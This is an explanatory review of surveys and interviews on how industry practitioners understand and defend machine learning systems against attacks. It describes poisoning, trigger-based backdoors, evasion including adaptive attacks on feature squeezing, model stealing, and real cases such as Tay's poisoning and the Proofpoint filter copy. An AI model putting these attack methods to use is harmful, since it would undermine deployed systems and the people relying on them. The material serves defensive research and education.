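# What practitioners report about securing deployed machine learning systems

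## Attacks on machine learning, defences, and how practitioners are surveyed

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how a model learns or predicts, and of defences against them. Its academic literature is large and mostly concerns models in isolation. Far fewer researchers have studied practitioners, the people who build, run or secure machine learning systems inside organisations. Since 2020, several groups have asked practitioners which attacks they have seen, which ones worry them and what defences they have put in place. The replies suggest that products have few defences despite the extensive research, though it is debatable whether this reflects neglect or sensible priorities. Interpreting the replies requires some knowledge of the attacks, because a respondent who reports "defences" may mean a retrained model or a password policy.

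### One model, from data collection to deployment

Suppose a bank uses a filter to stop fraudulent card payments. The bank collects past payments, X, with their amounts, times, merchants and countries. It gives each one a label, Y, of honest or fraudulent, mostly based on which charges customers later disputed. The filter is a function f with adjustable numbers w, called parameters, and training searches for values of w that make f(X, w) agree with Y. The filter then computes f(x, w) for each new payment x, and the bank blocks the payment or lets it through. An asterisk marks data that an attacker has altered, so X∗ is a tampered X. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) uses the same notation with ω in place of w.

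*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) draws each attack as an arrow across such a pipeline, from the step the attacker controls to the step where the harm appears. In poisoning, the attacker changes records, labels or both before training, and the bank finds out only when the finished filter makes worse decisions. A gang could dispute thousands of honest purchases so that Y∗ marks them as fraud. Someone who checks the labels might catch that. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) also describes clean-label poisoning, in which every label looks correct. In one version, the attacker crafts records that resemble a chosen target in the model's internal representation, which causes the trained model to misclassify the target.

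A backdoor is a form of poisoning with a narrower aim. The attacker plants records that are all labelled honest and share an unusual mark, such as an amount ending in 37 cents at one small merchant. The trained filter works normally on everyone else's payments and does well in the bank's accuracy tests, but it lets through a large fraudulent payment that carries the mark. An attacker who can write to the bank's servers may alter w directly instead of poisoning the data.

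Evasion attacks happen after training, when the model's parameters w are fixed. The attacker changes a payment x, whose correct label is y, into an adversarial example x∗, for which f(x∗, w) ≠ y. A fraudster with a copy of the model can compute which small change of amount, hour or merchant lowers the fraud score fastest. Without a copy, he has to learn by trial and error, and many of his payments are declined in the process.

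Other attacks on the deployed filter extract information from it without changing its decisions. In membership inference, the attacker queries the model to find out whether a given record was in X. This can work because models are often more confident on records from their own training data. Model inversion uses the model's outputs to reconstruct training data, such as the spending profile of a group of cardholders. In model stealing, the attacker submits many payments, records the model's responses and trains a substitute on them.

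A substitute is also a good place to rehearse evasion. MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, and one entry from 2019 concerns the email security company Proofpoint. Researchers at Silent Break Security noticed that Proofpoint's filter left its scores in the headers of emails. They sent many emails through it, trained a copy of the model on the scores, searched the copy for words that raised or lowered a score, and then wrote malicious emails that the real filter rated well. (Systems built on language models face prompt injection besides, where the attacker's instructions sit in the text that the model reads.)

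### Defences that change the model

Adversarial training prepares the filter for evasion by training it on altered payments generated during the process. In ordinary training, the bank picks w to minimise the average loss L(f(x, w), y), which grows as the prediction departs from the label. In adversarial training, it minimises the average of the largest loss that any x∗ within distance r of x can cause. For a big model, nobody can find that largest loss exactly, so the software searches for it in small steps. With ten steps per example, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

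Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy too. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) group it with other "empirical" defences, which are supported by tests rather than proofs, and say these defences are about as accurate as an unprotected model, or more so. This is generous to adversarial training, because a filter that must give the same answer for a neighbourhood of similar payments loses some of its ability to tell a fraud from an honest payment close by.

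Certified defences come with a proof. Depending on the method, the proof shows how much an input must change before its classification flips, how much information leaks over a number of queries, or how many poisoned records are needed to shift the model's error. Randomised smoothing is a common method against evasion. The software adds random noise to copies of a payment, classifies hundreds or thousands of them and takes the majority answer. The size of the majority determines a radius within which, with high confidence, no change can flip the result. Mink and colleagues list the general drawbacks of certified defences as lower accuracy, more complexity and sometimes a larger model. With smoothing, the bank would also need more computing time at every purchase. The proof doesn't cover changes outside the radius, such as when a fraudster splits one payment of 5,000 euros into fifty of 100.

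Differential privacy is meant to defend against membership inference and, to a degree, inversion. A training procedure A satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible trained models, P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S]. Including one customer's payment in the training data can therefore multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. At ε = 0.1 that factor is about 1.1, so an attacker learns almost nothing about whether the payment was included. At ε = 5 it is about 148, so the guarantee is weak.

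Engineers usually cap the influence of each record on each training step, add noise, and settle for a slightly looser definition of privacy. Capping takes extra computing time because the software has to work out each record's influence separately. The noise reduces accuracy, most of all where examples are few, which is a problem for fraud filters because fraud is rare. Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) also noted in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* that most software for privacy-preserving machine learning was new and hard for non-experts to use. The field had not settled on a standard defence against model stealing when Grosse and colleagues wrote in 2022.

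Many published defences against evasion did well in their original tests but failed soon afterwards, usually because those tests used attacks built for an undefended model. Feature squeezing, a detection method that Kakkad and colleagues list among the defences, is one example. Suppose the bank rounds each amount to the nearest ten euros and each time to the nearest hour, scores the payment in both exact and rounded form, and flags it if the scores differ. Attacks that rely on fine adjustments now fail, and the detection rate looks excellent.

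A fraudster who learns about the rounding can adjust his search for the x∗ with the largest loss L(f(x∗, w), y). He subtracts a penalty from the loss whenever the exact and rounded scores differ, so the search returns payments that fool the filter with or without rounding. An attack that accounts for the defence in this way is called an adaptive attack, and Mink and colleagues say such attacks are why research turned from empirical to certified defences. Adversarial training has held up better than most defences because it trains the model against a search rather than one fixed trick. Kakkad and colleagues still call this whole family of defences "proven effective", which is fair only for attackers who never adapt.

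### Measures that would protect any software

Access control, logging, backups and an incident plan help protect a model without changing it. Limiting queries slows down model stealing, and tight permissions on the label database keep out many would-be poisoners. In 2020, according to MITRE, an outside researcher could register an account in the private code repository of Clearview AI, a face recognition company, because someone had misconfigured the server. The repository held keys to cloud storage with 70,000 video samples. An intruder with that access could have tampered with training data, and adversarial training would not have kept them out.

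Even specialists do not draw a clear line between model-specific and general security measures. MITRE tags each countermeasure in ATLAS as AI, cyber or policy. It tags logging a model's inputs and outputs as cyber, and gives all three tags to red teaming, in which a separate team attacks the system with permission. MITRE counts a record of where the training data came from as an AI measure, whereas Boenisch and colleagues treat it as a general security practice adapted to machine learning.

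Surveys also mix defences specific to machine learning with general security measures. In 2020, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning* on interviews by a team at Microsoft and tabulated the answers to "Do you secure your ML systems today". Respondents could answer yes because they used differentially private training or because they had a firewall. Boenisch and colleagues asked their respondents about 14 security and privacy practices in a single list. Any total over such a list is a poor measure of how many models have protection of their own.

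### Three attacks on deployed systems

Practitioners often ask whether these attacks happen outside laboratories. They do, but documented cases are fewer than the literature might suggest. MITRE classifies the cases in ATLAS as incidents or exercises, which are mostly tests and demonstrations by researchers. Twelve of the first eighteen cases are exercises. Mink and colleagues cite three attacks as proof of a real threat. The targets were Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the malware service VirusTotal and the face recognition system of Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. Judging by MITRE's entries, their account of Tay is accurate, but their accounts of the other two attacks need correcting.

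Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and let it learn from its conversations. Users of the message board 4chan then carried out a simple poisoning attack that needed no technical skill. They coordinated to feed Tay racist and offensive language, partly through a "repeat after me" command that made it echo whatever they typed. The abuse entered the training data, Tay began to produce similar language towards people who had not provoked it, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

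VirusTotal lets people share suspicious files and have many antivirus products check them. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed a surge of reports about one family of ransomware, malware that locks files for payment. An unknown person had run an existing sample through metame, a tool that rewrites program code, and uploaded the many variants within a short time. Several antivirus vendors classified the variants as the same ransomware, although most would not run. Mink and colleagues describe the result as benign files misclassified as malware, but it would be more accurate to call the files broken copies of real ransomware. MITRE describes polluted training data but gives no measured loss of accuracy.

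The face recognition case was an attack on the Shanghai tax office, and MITRE lists a security team at Ant Group as the reporter. Two people bought identity data and high-resolution face photographs on a black market and opened accounts in the tax system under the stolen names. To pass the identity check, they used software that turned a still photograph into a video with blinking eyes, and a modified phone whose virtual camera fed that video to the check. They sent invoices through a shell company and took 77 million dollars in a scheme that began in 2018. MITRE classifies the attack as evasion, though it differs greatly from a computed adversarial example. A check that the camera was genuine might have stopped it without any change to the model.

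### What interviews and questionnaires can each show

An interviewer can find out what a respondent means. Bieringer and colleagues asked participants to draw their own pipeline and then talk through possible threats, so the drawing showed any attack that was misplaced or missing. Mink and colleagues did not mention security while participants described their work, to see who would raise it unprompted, and defined adversarial machine learning only after asking what participants already knew about it. Interviews can establish that an obstacle exists and how it arises, but not how common it is, and Mink and colleagues say they did not try to measure prevalence.

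Questionnaires provide counts and, if enough people answer, allow statistical tests. Grosse and colleagues calculated in advance that they would need 67 to 97 participants to detect a medium-sized effect, depending on the number of factors in the analysis. But a ticked box doesn't show whether the respondent understood the question, so their questionnaire described each attack and included an invented one as a check. Boenisch and colleagues first ran a pilot with open questions, because some people know an attack but not its name. They used the replies to write the closed questions for the main study.

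Surveys can be about as small as interview studies. The online survey by Kakkad and colleagues had twelve participants. The paper reports that about 95% of them had worked with machine learning algorithms, but no number of people out of twelve gives that percentage.

How a survey words its questions matters as much as its method. Siva Kumar and colleagues listed eleven attacks and let each organisation choose one, while Grosse and colleagues asked for a separate rating of each attack. An attack that ranked last in the first survey may still worry every organisation, because each could choose only one. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a later and larger survey that instead aimed to compare how people use AI at work with what researchers assume an attacker can access.

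Neither method captures attacks that nobody noticed, and both depend on who agrees to take part. Two multinational companies declined to join the study by Bieringer and colleagues after internal risk assessments, leaving smaller firms in the sample. Nine people looked at the 2022 questionnaire by Grosse and colleagues and declined to complete it because they felt they knew too little or thought the topic was irrelevant to their field. Without such people, a sample will probably overstate how much practitioners know.

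Seven research papers published between 2020 and 2026 report practitioners' answers to such questions. The survey by Boenisch and colleagues had 83 participants according to a later paper by Grosse and colleagues, but 72 according to another later paper by Kakkad and colleagues.

| Study | Year | Method | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | 2020 | Interviews | 28 organisations; at each, the roles of model developer and security lead, sometimes held by one person |
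| Boenisch and colleagues | 2021 | Online questionnaire | 83 or 72 machine learning practitioners |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 2022 | Interviews with a drawing task | 15 practitioners at European start-ups |
| Grosse and colleagues | 2022 | Anonymous questionnaire | 139 industrial practitioners |
| Mink and colleagues | 2023 | Interviews | 21 practitioners, mostly data scientists and data engineers |
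| Grosse and colleagues | 2023 | Survey | 271 industrial practitioners |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 2026 | Online questionnaire | 12 professionals in security or machine learning |

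## Microsoft's interviews with 28 organisations, 2020

In May 2020, Siva Kumar and seven colleagues at Microsoft presented a seven-page paper at the IEEE Security and Privacy Workshops. Grosse and colleagues credit it as the first work on machine learning security in the real world. The interviews fill only part of the paper, and much of the rest covers the Security Development Lifecycle, Microsoft's procedure for building security into ordinary software, and lists twelve gaps in tools and practice that appear when a company applies it to machine learning.

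### Who took part

The team interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each organisation, though sometimes one person held both roles. The paper counts answers by organisation, which hides any disagreement between the two. They probably did disagree at times, since Microsoft wrote in its blog post *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) that security analysts in particular saw the risk as futuristic.

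Eighteen of the organisations were large and ten were smaller. The 28 included Fortune 500 companies, governments and non-profits. Twenty-two worked in fields where security matters more than usual, such as banking. Ten relied on machine learning as a service, where a cloud provider ran the model and the organisation sent it data and received predictions.

### Much interest, few staff

All 28 organisations said AI security was important to their business. Five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning systems, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. When asked whether they secured their machine learning systems, 22 of the 25 that answered said no.

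The six are more informative than the 28 because an organisation has to budget for a post, but can tell Microsoft that security is important without spending anything. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body for the financial sector, quotes one bank that wanted to protect the client and employee information in its models but said "we don't have a plan in place".

Microsoft described the analysts' attitude as "marked cognitive dissonance" and argued that attacks on commercial systems had risen notably over four years. The post gives no figures for that rise, but cites the first entry in CVE (the public catalogue of software flaws) for a machine learning component of a commercial system, a first official warning that many models could be made to misclassify inputs, and a forecast by the market research firm Gartner. The CVE entry and the warning are evidence that weaknesses existed,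 but not that anyone had exploited them.

In 2020, a security analyst could reasonably have prioritised phishing over attacks on machine learning. Charles Clancy of MITRE, which published a catalogue of such attacks with Microsoft that autumn, took a similar view in Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*. He recalled a power-industry saying that squirrels are the electric grid's most dangerous enemies, and said that AI typically "isn't the first avenue" for adversaries, especially those who attack critical infrastructure.

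The interviews don't show whether Microsoft or the analysts were right, because that would require a count of attacks. Grosse and colleagues, whose survey came two years later, say they were the first to publish an estimate of real incidents that the media had not covered.

Some of the 22 organisations may have lacked good tools because nobody had made any by 2020. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 talk in which the security researcher Nicholas Carlini compared the field to cryptography before Claude Shannon gave it a mathematical basis, because researchers broke new defences so easily.

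### The ranking of attacks

The interviewers showed each organisation a list of eleven attacks and asked which one would do it the most damage. The list came from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written as part of a Microsoft project with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. The descriptions below follow that document.

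| Attack | What the attacker does | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Contaminates the training phase to get an intended result | 10 |
| Model stealing | Recreates the model through careful queries | 6 |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features used in the model through queries | 4 |
| Backdoored model | As a malicious provider, plants behaviour that a trigger sets off | 4 |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | 3 |
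| Adversarial examples | Modifies a query to get a desired response | 2 |
| Physical adversarial examples | Does the same with real objects, such as printed eyewear that fools face recognition | 0 |
| Reprogramming | Makes the model do a task that its owner never intended | 0 |
| Malicious provider recovering data | Queries a customer's model to extract the customer's training data | 0 |
| Supply chain attack | Compromises a model while someone downloads it for use | 0 |
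| Exploiting software dependencies | Uses an ordinary software flaw, such as a buffer overflow | 0 |

The fear of poisoning has some basis in research. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* cites an experiment on a model that uses patient data to predict the right dose of warfarin, a drug against blood clots. Researchers added malicious records at a rate of 8%, and the recommended dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. The same document uses Tay as an example of poisoning. That attack was one of the best known on a deployed model and targeted a chatbot made by Microsoft, the interviewers' employer, so people may well have had it in mind.

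Poisoning led model stealing by only ten votes to six, though. If organisations were equally likely to choose either, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time.

The order also depends on how the list divides up the attacks. Model stealing, model inversion and membership inference all extract information from a model through queries, and together they drew 13 votes. Combined into one entry, they might have ranked above poisoning. But backdoors are a form of poisoning, and adding their four votes would put poisoning first again, with 14. Evasion ranks low under any grouping, since its two entries drew only two votes in total.

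*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* also records whether each attack breaks the usual rules of access. Five of the six attacks that received votes do not, and these five account for 25 of the votes. Passwords and permissions would not stop most attacks of this sort. Someone who copies a model by querying it looks like a customer, and the people who corrupted Tay needed only Twitter accounts.

### Two mistaken expectations

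Developers expected popular machine learning libraries to be hardened against attack already. Libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch supply the code that searches for good parameters, while the developer supplies the data and chooses the loss to minimise. If a bank trains a fraud filter to minimise the ordinary average loss, even a bug-free library will return a filter that a fraudster can evade, because that loss doesn't reward resistance to altered payments. A bug-free library will also learn from poisoned labels if the training data contains them.

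Library developers can't switch on adversarial training for everyone, because it reduces accuracy and takes more computing time. Someone also has to decide which changes an attacker could make. The bank may know that a fraudster can easily choose another hour or amount but can't easily make a foreign card look domestic, while developers of a general library don't have that knowledge of cards.

Library authors can fix flaws in their own code, such as buffer overflows. Attacks that exploit these flaws are in the last row of the table, and no organisation chose them as the most damaging.

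Organisations that bought machine learning as a service similarly trusted the cloud provider to take care of security. Providers protect their servers and check who logs in, but many attacks arrive as normal, paid-for queries. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* describes an experiment in which researchers copied models hosted by Amazon and by BigML, a company that offers machine learning online. One of the BigML models predicted whether a person was a good credit risk, and copying it took 1,150 queries and less than ten minutes.

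Evasion works through the same channel. The American standards agency NIST (2025) describes attacks that use the confidence scores a service returns, and others that need only the final label, so hiding the scores makes evasion harder but doesn't prevent it. Recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. A provider can limit queries or watch for odd patterns, but it may not be able to distinguish a fraudster's experiments from a shop's legitimate queries during a busy period.

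The customers' expectation was understandable, because a bank that rents a finished model can't retrain it and the provider may be the only party able to change it. Their mistake was to assume that the provider had secured it. A bank could ask the provider which attacks it tests for, keep its own record of queries, and have staff check large payments regardless of the model's score.

### Two versions of the main figure

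According to the paper's introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, but the figure in its results is 22 of 25. The most likely explanation is that the authors counted the three organisations that abstained as having said no.

The percentages are almost the same, 89% and 88%, but an abstention can mean several things. An organisation might refuse to discuss its defences because it has some. If all three abstainers did secure their models, the share without protection would fall to 22 of 28, or 79%. The small sample size adds more uncertainty than the abstentions do. If the 25 had been a random sample of all organisations, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 96%. They were not, so the real uncertainty is larger.

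Later accounts used the introduction's figure of 25 of 28. Microsoft repeated it in October 2020, and Dark Reading reported that only three of the 28 companies thought they had the tools. The Global Risk Institute wrote that 25 of 28 firms "did not have protections", which is a stronger claim than lacking the right tools, since a firm can have some protection and still think it inadequate. The results support only the claim that 22 organisations said they did not secure their machine learning systems and three said they did. Those three may have meant only general measures such as a firewall.

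The ranking contains an error too. Each of the 28 organisations had one vote, but the votes add up to 29. Perhaps one organisation voted twice, or someone mistyped a number. Poisoning stays in first place whichever row loses a vote, so the error has little effect on the main result. But a seven-page paper with two counting problems in its main results deserves more caution than readers have usually given it.

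### The sample and the sponsor

The sample had no start-ups, which Bieringer and colleagues later studied. It leaned towards large organisations and fields that have long been concerned with security. These organisations were likely better prepared than a typical firm, so the study probably makes industry look more prepared than it was.

Microsoft's commercial interest could bias the findings the other way. The company sells cloud machine learning and security software, so a finding that customers feel unprepared and want guidance suits it. People interviewed by a vendor may also exaggerate how much they care about security, which could help to explain why they all called it important. The attack they ranked highest, data poisoning, is also the one that Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a guide for engineers, calls "the greatest security threat in machine learning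 today". The guide's reasons include the lack of standard ways to detect poisoning and the wide use of public datasets that nobody has vetted. Given those reasons, the interviewees and Microsoft may agree because both are right, or because the interviewers passed on their opinion.

None of this shows that the authors distorted the results. Boenisch and colleagues, who did not work for a vendor, also found low awareness a year later. Microsoft's name probably helped the authors get interviews at 18 large organisations. Bieringer and colleagues note that much research on industrial practitioners comes from corporate research groups, because companies are wary of discussing such matters with outsiders.

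### How the study became a baseline

Researchers who work on poisoning soon cited the ranking. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), which compares poisoning attacks on a common benchmark, describes the 28 organisations as "significantly more afraid" of poisoning than of other threats. A lead of ten votes to six can't establish a statistically significant difference. Cinà and Grosse (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, call poisoning the most feared threat on the same evidence. That is closer to the result, though 18 or 19 of the votes went to something else.

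In official guidance, NIST (2024) exaggerated the finding further, writing that a Microsoft report had revealed poisoning to be "the most critical vulnerability" of deployed machine learning in the eyes of industry. This rested on ten votes, which a reader would be unlikely to guess from NIST's wording. NIST's 2025 edition cites the same paper only for the statement that poisoning has gained more attention in industry, which the paper can support.

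Other groups used the study to design their own. Bieringer and colleagues ended their interviews by showing participants examples of attacks, chosen from those that industry considered relevant according to the Microsoft paper. They also contrasted the organisations' worry about theft and poisoning with the academic literature, which mostly dealt with evasion. In 2026, Kakkad and colleagues named the study as an inspiration for their survey. They summarise it as showing that most engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure these systems, although the paper's main counts are of organisations that lacked tools.

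Grosse and colleagues relied most directly on the Microsoft paper, building their questionnaire around the six attacks that had received votes, but they left out one of the six. They say that the paper distinguishes model stealing from "model extraction", and that they merged the two to avoid confusing participants. The paper's list of eleven attacks doesn't include model extraction. They seem to have confused it with model inversion, which is on the list but doesn't involve copying the model.

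The new questionnaire also left out the five attacks that received no votes. Its 139 respondents therefore could not rate supply chain attacks, though many organisations might have ranked them second in 2020.

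## Two studies of what developers know about the attacks, 2021–2022

Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations to choose an attack from a list, so their results could not show whether anyone there knew how the attack worked. Two groups of researchers, mostly at German institutes, then studied individual developers. Bieringer and colleagues had 15 people draw their systems and mark attacks on the drawings. Boenisch and colleagues gave 83 people a questionnaire and turned the answers into an awareness score. In both studies, developers knew more about ordinary security than about attacks on models.

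### How to record a mental model

A mental model is a person's picture of how a system works. It is simplified and often partly wrong, but people rely on it to decide what to do. A developer who pictures a fraud filter as a program on a server will protect the server. One who also pictures customer disputes flowing into the training data may think to check them too.

The interviews lasted about 40 minutes and took place online with a shared whiteboard. Participants described a current project, drew its pipeline, and talked about threats and countermeasures. The interviewers then showed them short descriptions of evasion, poisoning and membership inference, and asked them to add any relevant attack in a different colour. The interviewers could therefore tell which threats participants had identified before seeing the descriptions.

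The 15 people worked at only 11 companies, all European and with fewer than 200 employees, and seven of them came from three of these companies. Eight had management roles. They averaged 6.6 correct answers on an eight-question quiz about machine learning, where guessing would have given 2.7, so general ignorance of the field doesn't explain their mistakes about attacks.

To compare the interviews, the researchers labelled each sentence and sketch with codes such as "model stealing", "access control" and "doubting attacker". They then grouped the codes into categories and looked for patterns. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how consistently two coders applied the codes. The formula is κ = (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of items on which the coders agree and c is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.71 for the transcripts and 0.85 for the sketches. If chance alone would produce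 60% agreement, a kappa of 0.71 means that the coders agreed on about 88% of items. The coders read the material in much the same way, but both could still have misread a participant.

The first version of the study, *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021), described four ways developers' mental models varied. The 2022 version concentrated on two findings: developers mix up attacks on models with ordinary security, and they think about whole workflows, while most academic research considers a single model.

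### Keys, logins and the cloud

Participants often began by discussing an attack on the model but shifted to ordinary security. One, at a healthcare company, started with evasion and ended up discussing the keys an attacker would need. A colleague at the same company thought membership inference would require someone to log in to their computers and manipulate data, although querying the model is enough. A participant in retail said a poisoning attack would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure.

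Bieringer and colleagues classify the remark about Google as confused, because the infrastructure is irrelevant to poisoning as researchers study it. This seems too strict, since a poisoner would have to break in if a company kept its training data in Google's cloud and no outsider contributed to it. The remark would be wrong if customers or public websites supplied the data, because an attacker could then poison it without breaking in.

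However, participants didn't treat the two kinds of threat as interchangeable. Eleven of them mentioned data breaches and three mentioned membership inference, but the two came up together only twice. Ordinary code breaches, by contrast, came up seven times, six of them alongside model stealing. This overlap makes sense because a start-up loses its main asset either way, although locking the code repository prevents only the code breach.

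The drawings were also more complicated than the textbook sequence of data, training and testing. Twelve of the 15 participants included parts that the researchers had not expected, such as data capture, databases and user interfaces. They tended to place threats at the input, at the model itself or in the environment where it ran. One participant marked threats at both ends of the pipeline, where a competitor might corrupt the labelled data at the input and a customer might send a great many queries to the interface at the output.

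### One drawing in two colours

Participant 11 worked in business intelligence, had a doctorate, and had taken courses in machine learning but none in security. The participant drew a pipeline with a separate step for data capture and marked some threats on it in red before the interviewers had described any attack.

The interviewers then showed the participant the descriptions. In the one for poisoning, an attacker might want to install a backdoor, for example to make a cat-and-dog classifier label every image with a smiley as a cat. The participant added more attacks in blue, with the word "backdoor" pointing to the Python modules, the ready-made packages of code that the system used. The participant explained that an attacker could plant a backdoor only through modules that were "somewhat wicked".

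In ordinary security, a backdoor is a hidden way into a program, so the participant's answer would have made sense there. But the attack described enters through the training phase, so the participant should have marked the training data. A company that followed this drawing would inspect its packages but not its training data. Still, the participant had found a real threat, because malicious code in a package could tamper with the model.

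Participant 18, the healthcare developer who thought that membership inference required a login, marked no attacks. The only red mark in the drawing is a star on the most important step. The drawing alone does not show why attacks are missing, since the interviewers had asked only for relevant ones and the participant may have judged that none applied. The transcript helps explain the omission, because the participant also said that "we do not really protect the machine learning part".

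### Defences that nobody intended

Thirteen of the 15 participants mentioned a defence. All thirteen named an ordinary one, such as passwords or encryption, and eight also named something that makes attacks on the model harder.

The figure of eight is generous because it includes any technique that would hinder an attacker, and participants often used these techniques for other reasons. Three participants had people check the system's work but weren't thinking of security, while two others knew that such checks make attacks harder. Three used models whose decisions a person can follow, but only one did so for protection.

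When the model was unsure about an input, Participant 14's company added that input to the training set to train a better version. Bieringer and colleagues treat such retraining as a possible defence. It might help against evasion, because the model learns from examples that confused it, but it could also help a poisoner, because anyone who can send confusing inputs can get data into the training set. Whether it protects the company depends on who checks the labels. The same participant also described a deliberate defence, adjusting training so that the model reacted less to an adversary's changes.

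### Responsibility and real attacks

Four participants did not see attacks on machine learning as their responsibility. One called it a "concern of the other teams", and another thought the client was more likely to be compromised. Seven doubted that attackers had the motive or ability to attack. One healthcare developer could not see what anyone would gain by fooling the company's model. Nine believed they already had working defences, which the study did not test.

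Five participants didn't mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers asked. Six, including three of those five, said they felt unsure about the subject. Many also asked about defences against particular attacks, so their earlier silence wasn't simply indifference.

The attacks participants had seen were simple. Participant 10, at a cybersecurity company, had seen plenty of cases of "common criminals" committing partly automated fraud by exploiting gaps in the AI or in the processes around it. These criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning. Participant 9 worked on a product that let users upload images, and expected some users to try to get around its rules. The company had not seen much of this, so Participant 9 did not worry about poisoning.

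The study presents the fraud as evidence that attacks on machine learning happen outside laboratories. The evidence comes from one person, though, and a gap in "the processes" may have had nothing to do with the model. The fraud does resemble the Shanghai tax case, which required no knowledge of how the model worked.

### How the awareness score works

Boenisch and colleagues ran their survey from July to October 2020 and advertised it through LinkedIn, Reddit and their own institutions. Of the 1,471 people who clicked the link, 94 completed the questionnaire. They then removed the students, which left 83. The paper's breakdowns by region, education and experience also add up to 83, so the correct sample size is 83, not 72.

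Only about 6% of those who clicked finished the survey, and nobody received payment, so the sample probably overstates how aware developers are.

The score began with 18 items: the 14 security and privacy practices and four attacks. The attacks were inversion, poisoning, evasion and impersonation, in which someone imitates a victim's records to gain access. For each item, respondents could say they were unfamiliar with it, knew it but had not implemented the practice or a solution to the attack, or had done so.

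The study used factor analysis, which assumes that a single hidden quantity F, here awareness, influences all the answers. The answer to item j, on a standardised scale, is x_j = λ_j F + e_j, where e_j covers everything else that affects it. The loading λ_j measures how closely the answer follows F. The poisoning item had a loading of 0.663, so F accounts for 0.663², or 44%, of the variation in its answers. The study kept only the 13 items with loadings above 0.45. Across these items, F accounts for only 34% of the variation.

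The five dropped items included adversarial training and monitoring a deployed model's inputs, so knowing about either adds nothing to a respondent's score. That is odd for a measure of security awareness, but the items were dropped for statistical reasons, and this doesn't mean the authors thought the practices unimportant.

The final score is F rescaled to (F + 1.55)/3.76, so that the lowest respondent, at −1.55, receives 0 and the highest, at 2.21, receives 1. The median score was 0.39, which corresponds to an F of about −0.1. Factor scores normally average around zero, so the median respondent was close to the sample average.

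The paper describes the scale as relative but also uses the distribution of scores to illustrate "relatively low" awareness, which a relative scale can't establish. If the best-informed person had not taken part, almost everyone else's score would have been higher, even though they knew no more. The respondents' direct answers are better evidence. About 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks, although for each attack, more than half had at least heard of it.

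### Security and privacy compared

The score merges security and privacy, so comparing developers' knowledge of the two requires the answers about individual practices. A clustering algorithm sorted the 14 practices into three groups by how familiar respondents were with them.

| Practices | What respondents reported |
|---|---|
| Removing malicious training data, tracing where data came from, access control, secure servers, combining several models, monitoring inputs | Up to half had implemented them |
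| Adversarial training, rounding the model's outputs, delaying its responses, federated learning (training on data that stays on separate devices) | Few had implemented them, but more people had heard of them than of the group below |
| Differential privacy, homomorphic encryption (computing on encrypted data), watermarking (planting a secret trigger to identify stolen copies), linking records across datasets without revealing identities | Most were unfamiliar with them and very few had implemented them |

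Apart from watermarking, which protects the owner's property, the least familiar practices all protect privacy. The most popular group includes cleaning data and combining models, which developers often do to improve accuracy, so some may have ticked those boxes for that reason rather than for security. Accidental defences of this sort also came up in the interviews.

Working with personal data did not clearly make people more aware. Respondents whose data related directly to individuals had an average score of 0.35, compared with 0.44 for indirectly related data and 0.32 for data unrelated to people. The differences were not statistically significant. Most of the 64 EU respondents asked about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, said it had not changed their machine learning work at all. The changes others reported were mainly to storage, anonymisation and documentation, and one person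 had just "checked some boxes" in Amazon's cloud service.

Interview participants also often mentioned the GDPR, some before anyone asked about privacy. The law seems to have made developers think about how they store personal data, but much less about what a trained model might reveal.

Years of work in machine learning had the clearest link with the score, with a correlation of 0.36. Academic degree and company size had no detectable effect. About 65% of respondents called the security of their models important or very important, but the correlation between how important they rated it and their score was only 0.07. With 83 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.15 and 0.28, which rules out a strong link but not a weak one.

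### What a drawing shows and a score hides

On the questionnaire, Participant 11 could have ticked "familiar" beside poisoning and received credit, because no question would have revealed the misplaced backdoor. Self-reported knowledge was a poor guide to understanding in the interviews too. The retail participant had attended lectures on attacks but associated poisoning with neural networks, although it is a general attack. Participant 9, who reported no training in security, correctly explained that someone could send in 100,000 images, collect the results and build a model from them.

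The word "familiar" also meant different things in the two studies. Bieringer and colleagues offered four levels of familiarity, and participants were to choose "familiar" only if they could write down the attack's mathematical formulation. Most had heard of the common attacks, but only one participant claimed to be familiar with any of them, and the attack was evasion. Boenisch and colleagues offered no level between "familiar" and "unfamiliar", so someone who had only heard of evasion could easily have chosen "familiar".

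An interview can also reveal defences that a list omits. Participant 15, who worked in computational linguistics, said the company made little use of software that generates text because people might abuse it. Leaving out a risky feature is a sensible precaution, but it was not among the 14 practices, so it would not have raised anyone's score.

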